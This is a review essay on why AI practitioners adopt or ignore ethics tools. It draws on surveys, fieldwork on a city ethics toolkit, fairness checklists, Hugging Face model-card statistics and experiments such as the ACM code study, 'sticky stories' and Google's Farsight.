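Practitioners describe several ways in which ethics tools do not fit their work. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Fairness toolkits mostly evaluate a model's predictions, so they are little help to teams still labelling data or choosing the model's inputs. Practitioners in finance have to work with legal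 definitions of discrimination and restrictions on collecting demographic data, which general-purpose tools do not address. Teams that build chatbots need to assess whole conversations, but the standard fairness libraries are for systems that sort cases into categories. Only 19 of the 161 papers propose a new tool for a particular application, field or stage of development.

The complaint about knowledge is more of a problem for the externality argument, because it arises even with tools that already speak engineers' language. Fairness toolkits offer many statistical measures, and practitioners who want to use them often do not understand how the measures differ. One measure, disparate impact, compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Another, equal opportunity, compares how often each group gets one among the people who qualify for it. Mim gives the condition for equal opportunity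 between groups 1 and 2 as

$$\frac{TP_1}{TP_1+FN_1}=\frac{TP_2}{TP_2+FN_2}$$

where TP is the number of qualified people whom the model correctly accepts and FN is the number whom it wrongly rejects.

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In the first group 60 applicants would repay, and in the second 30 would. A model that approves exactly those 90 people satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts every applicant who would repay. But it approves the first group twice as often as the second, so it does badly on disparate impact. The bank can use the toolkit to calculate both numbers, but not to decide which one matters.

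Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their models with the ones they picked. Their profession already used the toolkit's vocabulary. These practitioners needed training, and instructions in more familiar terms would probably not have replaced it.

### Externality against its rivals

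Practitioners' complaints support the view that ethics tools go unused because their language and place in the workflow make them seem external. They give much less support to the idea that it matters who made the tool. The guidelines that executives struggled with came from technology companies, and practitioners in several recent studies had similar difficulty turning their own employers' policies into everyday engineering work.

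Outside authority does not seem to put practitioners off either, at least when it is the law. They often cite regulation when they want their company to invest in responsible AI, and some companies have prepared for new rules before anybody enforced them. In 2019, Vakkuri and colleagues found that regulation forced developers to consider ethical issues and made them more aware of them. Regulation may produce grudging compliance, which could make ethics tools less effective even when practitioners adopt them.

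Low priority is a better-supported explanation. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics in technology companies and observed industry workshops and training. According to a policy brief on the research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, companies organise their work around product launches. Ethics is hard to quantify, so it is easy to put off when a launch is close. The participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of continually arguing for fairness in organisations that care more about performance metrics and rapid innovation. People with this complaint already accept ethics as part of their job but cannot get others to give it priority.

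Ethics staff may also get results only by asking for less. *Minimum Viable Ethics* describes how ethics work in companies narrows until it can do little about moral questions beyond legal compliance or product quality. A tool that stays in use because it is similarly narrow fits in very well, but it would be of little use to a practitioner with a more fundamental objection to a product.

The timing of the rise in adoption also supports the priority explanation. Practitioners were still complaining in 2024 and 2025 that the tools were too general, though use had already grown. That would be surprising if generality had been the main reason the tools went unused. During the same years, companies hired specialists, wrote internal policies and included some of the work in performance targets. This support seems a more likely cause of the rise than any improvement in the tools' wording. However,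 many practitioners adapted public tools to their own workflows, so they may have made the tools less external themselves once they had a reason to make the effort.

Low priority could also explain part of the other two complaints, since a company that took this work seriously could pay for training and for somebody to tailor a checklist to its products. Poor fit makes the problem worse, because a badly fitting tool takes longer to use and a team with little time will drop it first. On the testimony alone, low priority seems the more basic problem. But there are reasons to suspect that practitioners understate how much it matters that a tool seems external to their field.

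### Why self-reports can mislead

Interviews about responsible AI mostly miss the people who think it has nothing to do with them, because those people seldom volunteer. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that motivated practitioners are more likely to take part in evaluations of responsible AI tools. They argue that most earlier research is about "champions", people who already promote ethical practice at work. Champions readily report a lack of time or support, but they are very unlikely to say that the work is irrelevant to them. Many of the data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues met at one organisation did consider it irrelevant to them.

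Larger samples still have this problem. Baldwin and colleagues recruited through online forums for people interested in AI and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. On Prolific they accepted only people who used AI tools at least weekly, and they excluded 120 participants who did not finish the survey. Morley and colleagues relied on acquaintances sharing a link, which tends to reach people who are already interested in the subject.

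Those who take part have reasons to give respectable answers. Hardly anyone will tell an ethics researcher that ethical design is unimportant, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence of what respondents care about at work. Half of the respondents also said they would leave their employer over significant ethical concerns, but saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to leaving. Respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising concerns about a product, while the interviewees said the opposite. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have understood all the questions and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

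The wish to make a good impression also affects the reasons practitioners give. "I had no time" and "the guidance was too vague" put the blame elsewhere, while "I don't think this is my job" and, even more, "I was afraid of what the test would find" reflect badly on the speaker. An engineer who wants to keep ethics work out of their job, or to protect a decision from being challenged, might therefore complain about the workload, and the interviewer would record workload as the obstacle.

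Even candid practitioners may not know why they didn't use a tool, because often they never decided against it. A data scientist who never opened the checklist in the shared folder has no moment of refusal to remember, and has to come up with a reason when somebody asks. If the interviewer then shows them the checklist, they may honestly find it abstract, but that can't be why they never opened it. People also cannot say what they would have done with a better tool, or with two free hours and a supportive manager, unless they have had the chance to find out.

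## What happens to ethics tools once they are in use

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with self-reports by watching people work or by examining the records a tool leaves behind. Studies of both kinds suggest that a familiar format helps a tool get adopted, but that adoption often brings little ethical content. In the most detailed study inside an organisation, a team used a well-fitted toolkit conscientiously but ended up with worries that the team had no authority to resolve.

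### An ethics toolkit in a European city

Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, describe an unnamed large European city that built its own ethics toolkit. About five years earlier, the city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data, developed with citizens and businesses. It then brought together in-house ethics experts and designers, who turned the manifesto into a workshop designed around how the city's technical teams work.

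An ethics expert leads a team's first workshop. The team gathers around a poster the size of a tablecloth and goes through four steps:

1. The members agree on what their project is for and whom it serves.
2. They answer questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project.
3. They score themselves on each value and list the risks where the score is low.
4. They choose ways to reduce those risks and write them up as a brief, which they can cut off the poster and hang by their desks.

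Afterwards, the team is supposed to run a shorter version for each new project. The experts advise the team to appoint one member as "Ethics Owner" to keep the process going.

This toolkit is hardly external. Colleagues in the same organisation made it to suit the way the teams work, and each team decides for itself what to do, although the manifesto behind the toolkit came from higher up in the organisation. If the externality argument is right, we should expect practitioners to adopt a tool like this one.

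Rattay joined two of the city's teams in autumn 2023, when the workshop materials had been in use for about a year. The fieldwork was five weeks in person and about three months of online meetings before and after. Rattay worked as a designer on one project, a route planner for people with impaired mobility, conducted 13 formal interviews, and attended 45 meetings. The paper focuses on one team, with five core members, that had kept using the toolkit.

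That team had clearly adopted it. Its members had already run a workshop by themselves, and Rattay watched them hold three more. Much of the credit belongs to the Ethics Owner, a data scientist. The team planned its work in three-week periods and considered only tasks from a shared to-do list, so the Ethics Owner rewrote the workshop's ideas as tasks. One was to design the route planner for a second type of user with more complicated needs. The Ethics Owner noted in the task that a designer should take part, for fear that somebody would forget.

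Here a researcher could see that a tool's place in the workflow matters, without relying on anyone's memory. The city's designers had tailored the workshop to technical teams, but someone on the team still had to fit the toolkit into its workflow by turning each idea into ordinary work.

### Unsettled roles and moral stress

Using the toolkit made the team less sure what its job was. People in the city saw the legal department as responsible for ethical decisions, especially those about regulatory compliance. The workshops taught the team to notice problems that no regulation covered. It then had to judge which of these to raise with other departments, though it often had no mandate to change the project. The project manager said a manager would eventually have to sign off on "a sort of political choice".

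One team built a computer vision model to measure how much of a pavement a wheelchair user could use. They realised only after building it that it could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, so the city could use it to fine people without making the streets any more accessible. They took precautions against this, but they also wanted to be open about their models and perhaps share them, which made misuse harder to rule out.

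The Ethics Owner had a more basic worry about the route planner, that an app for avoiding obstacles would take the pressure off other departments to remove them. The team decided to share its obstacle data with city officials, which was about all it could do without a say in street design.

Abbott's theory of professions suggests that a team will resist a tool that gives the team's decisions to someone else. In this case, the toolkit gave the team more to feel responsible for but didn't change who had the power to decide.

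Rattay and colleagues interpret the team's discomfort as moral stress, a term from management research for people's anxiety about whether they can meet their moral obligations. Nurses experience something similar when they know what a patient needs but lack the time or authority to provide it. Researchers most often attribute moral stress to heavy workloads, time pressure and unclear roles. They have linked it to worse patient care, avoidance of moral decisions and people leaving their jobs.

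*Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper from the same fieldwork, adds that ethics tools are "a moral comment on the existing practices". Asking people to reflect on the ethics of their work can suggest that something was wrong with it before. Rattay was impressed by how well the team had integrated the toolkit, but the members seemed to feel they were failing. The Ethics Owner disliked that title and said it "feels heavy".

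Contextualised tools could create a new obstacle, moral stress, although the argument for them assumes that fitting a tool to a field creates none. People often cope with moral stress by narrowing their view of what they are responsible for, whereas an ethics toolkit is supposed to broaden it. An engineer who calls fairness a policy question may therefore be avoiding distress as well as blame.

Rattay and colleagues suggest that moral stress can explain why so few teams adopt ethics materials. Their evidence does not support this very well. The team they studied kept using the toolkit despite the stress, and a team that never opens a toolkit cannot be distressed by it. At most, moral stress could explain why some teams stop using a toolkit after a serious start. The second team might have been a useful comparison, but they report little about it.

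It is also unclear how much of the stress came from the toolkit. The researchers inferred the stress from what people said and did, and they had not observed the team before it started using the toolkit. They count it as a sign of moral stress that members asked what they were doing wrong, but people often ask visiting experts this. The release of ChatGPT had also brought the team a lot of attention from other departments, which would have put it under pressure even without the toolkit.

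Rattay and colleagues recommend emotional support, such as debriefing sessions, along with a commitment from the whole organisation. Support may well help, but much of the team's uncertainty arose because nobody had decided who could change or stop a project on ethical grounds. Deciding that seems more important than giving people a place to talk about their frustration.

Rattay and colleagues acknowledge that the city was close to a best case. The team was kind and committed, and it mostly built prototypes for a public body that wanted to act responsibly. A less patient company with a product to launch would probably find the same toolkit harder to use.

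### Fitting a fairness checklist to a team

The city could afford to employ people to tailor a toolkit to its teams, but most organisations have to adapt a general-purpose tool themselves. Two studies of the same AI fairness checklist, conducted mainly by Microsoft researchers, give some idea of how much work this takes.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed an AI fairness checklist through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies. They wanted to avoid mistakes made in other fields. In aviation, manufacturers often wrote the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items they thought redundant, or bundled them together, and checklist misuse contributed to several crashes in the 1980s.

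The practitioners mostly liked the idea of a checklist. The individuals who drove fairness work at their companies risked being seen as holding everybody up, and one called themselves "the annoying squeaky wheel". A formal process would give them an accepted time to raise concerns.

Practitioners felt strongly that the checklist Madaio and colleagues were developing should match their existing workflow. Many AI ethics checklists follow a list of principles, but this one follows six stages of a project, from envisioning a system to updating it after launch. Madaio and colleagues also looked for moments when teams already paused and could go through the items.

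Some items did not fit, even though the structure was familiar. Practitioners expected trouble consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after launch. Product teams typically already monitored a system's speed and revenue after launch, but they had no process for monitoring fairness, even when they had tested for it before release.

Practitioners also worried about box-ticking. Numerical thresholds would be easy to game, so the checklist has none. Teams instead have to "define fairness criteria" and scrutinise their plans for possible harms. This makes the checklist harder to complete without thinking, but leaves each team more to work out.

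Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, returned to the checklist and asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they had adapted it to their own projects, or how they would. The practitioners described several kinds of work:

- Changing the content, for example by adding American rules on the privacy of health records.
- Changing the structure, for example by skipping stages or grouping items by theme.
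- Attaching the checklist to an existing process or to the team's project software.
- Turning each item into a task with a deadline and somebody to do it.

One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study loved a checklist item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" The same participant wanted to add fairness to privacy reviews, because people were tired of reviews and the topics overlapped. Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could then get lost among the privacy questions. They add that project software is often built for tasks a team completes once, whereas fairness may need attention throughout a system's life.

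Nobody was clearly responsible for this work. Participants mostly expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist, but many did not know who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a release if it had not. The city had much the same problem, although these participants worked mainly for large technology companies.

Adapting the checklist could also be useful in itself. A data science manager described discussing ethics at the start of a project, including whether a model should use race or gender. When the question came up again later, the team could refer back to what it had agreed. If a team learns mainly by adapting a tool, it might learn less from one that already fits its work perfectly.

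The 2024 study relies on interviews, so it shares the weaknesses of self-reports. Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist and a fourth had used another ethics checklist, so the other nine were largely imagining what they would do. The comments on privacy reviews and on power both came from a policy adviser who had not used a checklist. The study gives a plausible account of the work that adaptation requires, but it can't establish how often teams do that work or whether it improves their systems.

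For the externality argument, the important point is that contextualisation has a cost, which a general-purpose checklist leaves each team to pay.

### Expertise and existing processes

A tool can also affect who has a right to do ethical work. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, argues that standards and policies make a particular kind of expertise official. Lawyers have the strongest claim to deal with a value if a standard treats it as a legal compliance issue, whereas engineers or designers do if the standard treats it as an engineering or design problem.

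Wong's example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework lists user experience specialists among the people who should take part in managing AI risks, so they can cite it when they ask to be included. Wong does not show that companies have listened to them more as a result. But the example fits Abbott's account of professions competing for control over work, and it suggests a drawback of tailoring ethics tools to one profession. If a company rewrites its fairness checklist in engineers' terms, engineers may be more likely to use it, but designers may have a weaker case for being involved.

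Wong also suggests designing standards and processes so that ethical work can "piggyback" on them. For example, *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) found that privacy impact assessments gave technology workers new opportunities to argue for fairness. Data protection law often requires these assessments, so companies already had to find time for them. The policy adviser in the checklist study had this approach in mind.

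However, an accepted process does not help when the people who care about a problem have no power over it. In 2018 Wong met a user experience worker at a large software company who had learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families at borders. The client wanted help with its installation of the software. The worker and a colleague drafted a letter of objection, and a senior executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs. The company gave the work to an outside contractor. The employees had already recognised and described the problem, so a better tool for doing either would not have changed the outcome.

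An outside name can help a tool, contrary to what the externality argument would predict. The Data Ethics Canvas, from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, is a single page of questions about a project's data and the people it affects. The institute counted 3,525 downloads in 2024. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had used the Canvas. One said that when colleagues asked why the team was questioning things, it could point to the Canvas as proof that "We're not just making this stuff up". Another thought that the non-profit's name reassured small companies.

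Users also liked the short format. One said anything called a playbook was off-putting because it meant a lot of reading. But the Canvas leaves users to work out what to do about the problems they find, and people who ran workshops with it often did not know whether anything happened afterwards. Two participants said it had helped prevent projects from going ahead. Five said it had allowed projects to proceed, because people could see how to deal with their concerns. Without details of those projects, we cannot know whether the teams removed a risk or merely became more comfortable with it.

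Seven of the interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute, and most of the 22 championed the Canvas in their organisations, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than the average user.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Researchers can learn about people who are not champions from the records of tools in wide use. The largest collection consists of model cards, which are short documents about an AI model's training, performance, intended uses and limitations. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, uses the card as the main page for each model. The card is a README file, a familiar format that programmers already use to explain their software.

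The model card has been a success as a format. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found that 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had cards. By 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67 percent of nearly two million models had a card, and the median card was about 238 words long.

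Ethical content has not kept up. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched the cards for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse. They used the same 2022 data as Liang and colleagues and a much larger set from July 2024, which makes it possible to compare the two dates:

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 74,970 | 765,973 |
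| Models with a card | 42.8% | 60.2% |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Distinct risk-related sections, after removing copies, as a share of cards | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Even these figures overstate how often developers describe risks. Of the 64,116 risk-related sections in 2024, 52,983 were the unfilled default template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the total, described a risk. The number of distinct sections rose from 322 to 2,672, so the site has more ethical writing than before, but it makes up a smaller share of what developers publish.

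Developers are much more willing to write about training. In the 2022 data, 74 percent of cards had a section on it, compared with 17 percent for limitations and 2 percent for environmental impact. Some programs for building models automatically insert an estimate of carbon emissions, and this software wrote most of the environmental sections. The estimates may be useful to readers, but they are not evidence that the developers thought about the environment.

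Some developers are bad at documentation in general, and leave sections other than ethics empty too. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that the sections most often left empty were intended use, training data and evaluation data.

In the newest large study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and scored how complete it was. On average, the program found only 19.5 percent of the information it looked for in the model-card category, which includes technical details as well as limitations and ethical considerations. It found training datasets for 39 percent of the models.

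The low score is partly a result of the method. The same analysis found a meaningful description for only 211 of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe when the typical card has more than 200 words. The program probably missed a lot of ordinary text. By contrast, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that roughly 60 percent listed uses the developers advised against. That sample is small, and it may have included better-known models than a random draw would.

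Some filled-in sections also have limited value. In 2022, 89 percent of the limitations sections in the cards for the 100 most downloaded models included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for use in finished products. A disclaimer can protect users, but it also shifts the blame to anyone who ignores it, much as Gieryn's scientists did when they separated research from its applications. Rao and colleagues found that developers wrote mostly about bias and other technical failings and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in databases of real incidents.

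Developers may leave a section blank for many reasons:

- They regard ethics as irrelevant to the model.
- They do not know the risks, perhaps because they adapted somebody else's model.
- They find the section hard to write. Hugging Face's own research found that users had the most difficulty with limitations and uses.
- They have covered the subject in a paper or on another model's card.
- They uploaded the model as an experiment and do not expect anybody to use it.

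Only the first reason is clearly about externality. The last reason may account for a large share of the blanks, since only about 3 percent of the 2.9 million models in Erfan and colleagues' data had more than 100 downloads. Popular models are better documented. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, and 39 percent of the top 100 cards discussed limitations, compared with 17 percent overall.

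Good model cards and popularity may go together because well-funded teams are more likely to produce both good models and good documentation, rather than because one causes the other. To test whether documentation itself affects popularity, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. But a Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, spending about 40 minutes on each, so the result shows how readers respond to documentation, not whether writing a card changes what a developer thinks or builds.

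A familiar format is not enough to get developers to complete the ethical sections of a document. Developers accepted the model card as part of publishing a model and filled in the parts they would probably have written anyway. Most left out the ethical sections or left the template text unchanged, even though those sections were in the same file and needed no separate step.

### Licences and conference statements

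Licences are another familiar format. Anyone who publishes a model can attach a licence that sets out how others may use it. Some licences have behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses, such as harming children. A developer who chooses one of these licences adopts an ethical text that somebody else has written.

Licences are fairly common. Erfan and colleagues found one for 73 percent of the models they examined, far above their average score for model-card information. An older analysis of 159,000 models by Pepe and colleagues, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found a licence for 32 percent and information about bias for 18 percent. Erfan and colleagues left out models with few downloads, so the difference between 32 and 73 percent does not reliably measure growth in licensing. Both figures include ordinary software licences with no ethical terms, so neither measures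 the adoption of behavioural-use clauses.

Even a count of only the clauses that restrict use would be hard to interpret. Some of these licences require anyone who adapts a model to pass the restrictions on, so the number can grow without new developers making an ethical choice. The clauses guarantee some ethical content on paper, whereas a section of a model card can be left blank. Their effect depends on users reading them and somebody enforcing them, and a website that hosts models has no record of the harmful uses that people decided against.

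In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for machine learning research, required authors to submit a statement of their work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. It later replaced the statement with a checklist that includes both societal impact and technical matters, such as whether other researchers could reproduce the results.

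Both versions of the NeurIPS requirement, the written statement and the checklist, used formats that researchers already knew from writing papers and filling in submission forms. But authors had to comply to publish at the conference, so the number of statements is not evidence that researchers found them relevant. The checklist is quicker to complete, but it also makes it easier to give a minimal answer, which practitioners in the fairness checklist study feared. We also can't tell from the statements alone whether writing them changed anyone's research. The conference introduced the requirement for all authors at once, so there was no comparable group of NeurIPS papers from the same year without it.

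## What controlled studies have found

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether engineers ignore ethics tools because the tools seem external. Researchers would have to randomly assign engineers to two groups and give both the same ethical content, presenting it to one group as something from outside their field and to the other as part of their work. Controlled experiments of any kind are rare in this field, and Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed. Their review left out general software engineering research, which includes an early experiment on a code of ethics.

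### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changed how developers said they would act.

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, mostly drawn from dilemmas that developers had posted online, and for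 each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one vignette, the choice was between copying the company's code to a personal drive to work on it at home and staying late at the office.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it, and even that gap of 21 percentage points was not significant. Other vignettes left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 63 students said they would take source code home. The experiment also measured intentions, and people may behave differently under a real deadline.

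The study compared having the code with not having it, so it didn't test the effect of seeming external either. The ACM is computing's own professional society, so in one sense the code came from inside the field. If the null result is right, coming from an insider is not enough to make a code work. However, only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM, and the rest had no reason to see it as their own.

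The experiment loosely replicated a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect, although several other studies outside computing had found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics. No later study seems to have replicated the experiment with developers. The result has still been influential. For example, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, though one questionnaire is weak evidence for such a general claim.

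A more suggestive side finding came from a vignette resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during inspections. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, but 12 of the other 44 said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of infamous cases might influence them more than a code of ethics. However, the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow news about engineering scandals may already care more about ethics.

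Ethics courses may have a similar problem to codes. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi of computer science students taking a computing ethics course in the United States. When making decisions, few of the students referred to the ethical theories they had encountered. The study examined how students reason and was not a trial. To learn whether the same material would affect students' decisions more inside a programming course, researchers would have to teach it both ways and compare the decisions students later made.

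### What engineers build and what managers recommend

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) judged engineers by the algorithms they built rather than by their stated intentions. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them in a university bootcamp, wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found in a job application. The bootcamp participants had good reason to try hard because the task was graded homework.

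The researchers randomly assigned the engineers either sound training data or data from an unrepresentative sample. Among those with the unrepresentative data, one group also received a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another received the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias. But most engineers did not follow its advice, and they produced worse algorithms than engineers who had only the reminder.

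Most of these engineers didn't apply the paper even though it addressed the exact problem they were working on. This counts against the hope that practitioners will use ethical guidance once it is about their own task. Lack of knowledge seems to explain the result better than the paper seeming external to their field, although the paper also took longer to read than a reminder. Engineers with sound data also worked longer and responded more strongly to financial or other incentives, so rewards may do more when people have good material to work with.

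A second experiment came closer to changing only the presentation of an ethical argument. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether companies in two fictional cases should use AI for hiring and lending. Before answering the second case, the managers read an expert's report on the ethics of the system. Some read a sociologist's report in ordinary prose, and others read a physicist's report that made the same points, repeated them in mathematical notation and was typeset like a scientific paper.

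The scientific version of the report had more influence in both directions. It lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the AI system by a further 0.21 standard deviations when it opposed the system, and raised them by a further 0.27 when it favoured the system. So the way an ethical argument looks can change what people recommend, even if its substance stays the same.

But the participants were managers, not physicists, and the more persuasive version was probably less familiar to many of them. They may have deferred to science. If engineers preferred a mathematical version of an ethics checklist, researchers would need to find out whether the engineers recognised their own language or were impressed by the notation.

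### Stories for practitioners who see no ethical problem

Field observations by Nahar and colleagues give the most direct evidence that practitioners can regard ethics tools as irrelevant to their work. In 2023 the researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. Its governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, coached data scientists and answered their questions.

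The data scientists largely ignored the templates anyway. One filled in the parts about data sources, which helped with an immediate task, but skipped those about fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. Another team completed them retroactively to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

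The practitioners had coaching and clear instructions, so lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught the practitioners to associate AI ethics with race and gender, and that they therefore dismissed it when a project involved neither. Ethics would then have seemed external in a sense, but because of the subject's reputation rather than the template. Client deadlines also took priority over ethics in project meetings, so low priority remains a possible explanation. The researchers observed only one organisation and could not record the meetings.

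The researchers responded by designing "sticky stories", short accounts of harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

A language model writes the stories from a description of the practitioner's project. It looks for people a developer might overlook, combines them with different types of harm, and rewrites the results to make them more surprising, concrete and severe. For comparison, the researchers had the same model write ordinary stories of harm from a single direct instruction. These stories were also about the practitioner's own project and were of similar length.

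To find practitioners who were not already enthusiasts, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of machine learning evaluation and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. The final sample of 29 practitioners still included five champions of responsible AI. Each participant worked through two fairness questions from Microsoft's impact assessment template, the first without stories and the second with either ordinary or sticky ones. The researchers assigned the type of story at random.

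| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed on first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed on second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm on first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added on second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The type of story had large effects. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, it accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how much longer people spent on the second task and 49 percent of the variation in new categories. People given ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one asked whether they could copy a story in as the answer. One person in the sticky group had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code generation, but then accepted that a system could work badly for code not written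 in English.

Some of the paper's summary figures make the difference look bigger than it was. According to its introduction, people with sticky stories spent ten times more time identifying harms, but on the second task they spent twice as long. They had also spent less time and found fewer categories than the other group on the first task. Across both tasks, they found an average of 2.19 categories of harm, compared with 1.54 in the other group. That is still an advantage, but a much smaller one than the comparison of new categories suggests.

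#### Relevance, surprise or severity

It would be natural to conclude that the sticky stories worked because they were about the practitioner's own system. But the ordinary stories were too. In a separate check of 240 stories, a language model judged whether each one had the intended qualities, and its judgements of relevance, surprise and concreteness mostly agreed with a researcher's:

| Share of stories with the quality | Ordinary | Sticky |
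|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 97.9% | 89.2% |
| Surprising | 35.4% | 78.3% |
| Severe | 68.3% | 99.2% |
| Concrete | 1.7% | 100% |

The sticky stories were slightly less relevant to the project, so greater relevance cannot explain why they did better. Surprise, severity and concreteness all differed greatly, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Concreteness differed the most, but that does not prove it had the largest effect.

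Relevance may still be necessary, because nobody tested surprising and severe stories about somebody else's system. A language model's relevance rating also cannot establish that practitioners will relate to a story. One participant said a fairness goal did not apply to their system, then read a sticky story about it and exclaimed that it was "topical" because it reminded them of their wife's country. Vivid detail may make people see that a relevant problem is theirs. This would support a version of the externality argument in which naming the right field or project is only a first step.

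Surprising and severe stories also have drawbacks. Two participants found some of the stories far-fetched, and Nahar and colleagues warn that practitioners may become numb to extreme stories if they see them regularly. An implausible story could also confirm a sceptic's belief that responsible AI is not about real engineering.

The experiment measured time, harms listed and signs of reflection in what people said aloud during a session of about an hour. Two months later, the researchers wrote to all 29 participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. Six of them were from the sticky group, and they described changes such as recruiting a more diverse group for data collection or tightening checks on labels. This is encouraging, but people who had acted were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified the changes.

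### Farsight and the place of a tool in the workflow

The sticky stories appeared in a separate assessment form, whereas Farsight, a tool from researchers at Google and elsewhere, shows possible harms in the software where people are already working. It is for people who prototype AI applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. Before designing it, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they typically thought about harm while writing prompts.

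Farsight reads the prompt as the user writes it and shows an alert symbol with a level of concern. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with news reports about similar AI failures and a list of possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The user can then open a larger, editable diagram that branches from each use to the people it affects and the harms they might suffer. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out this diagram.

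In the evaluation, 42 Google employees first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They were then randomly assigned, 14 to each group, to use Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide while working on a system for detecting toxic text. The guide combined a Microsoft exercise with a list of harms in a separate document. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, again without help.

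On this last task, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than at the start, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The gains were more than one standard deviation, which is very large for an exercise of at most 25 minutes. They are also more informative than the number of harms people listed while using Farsight, because that count included the language model's suggestions.

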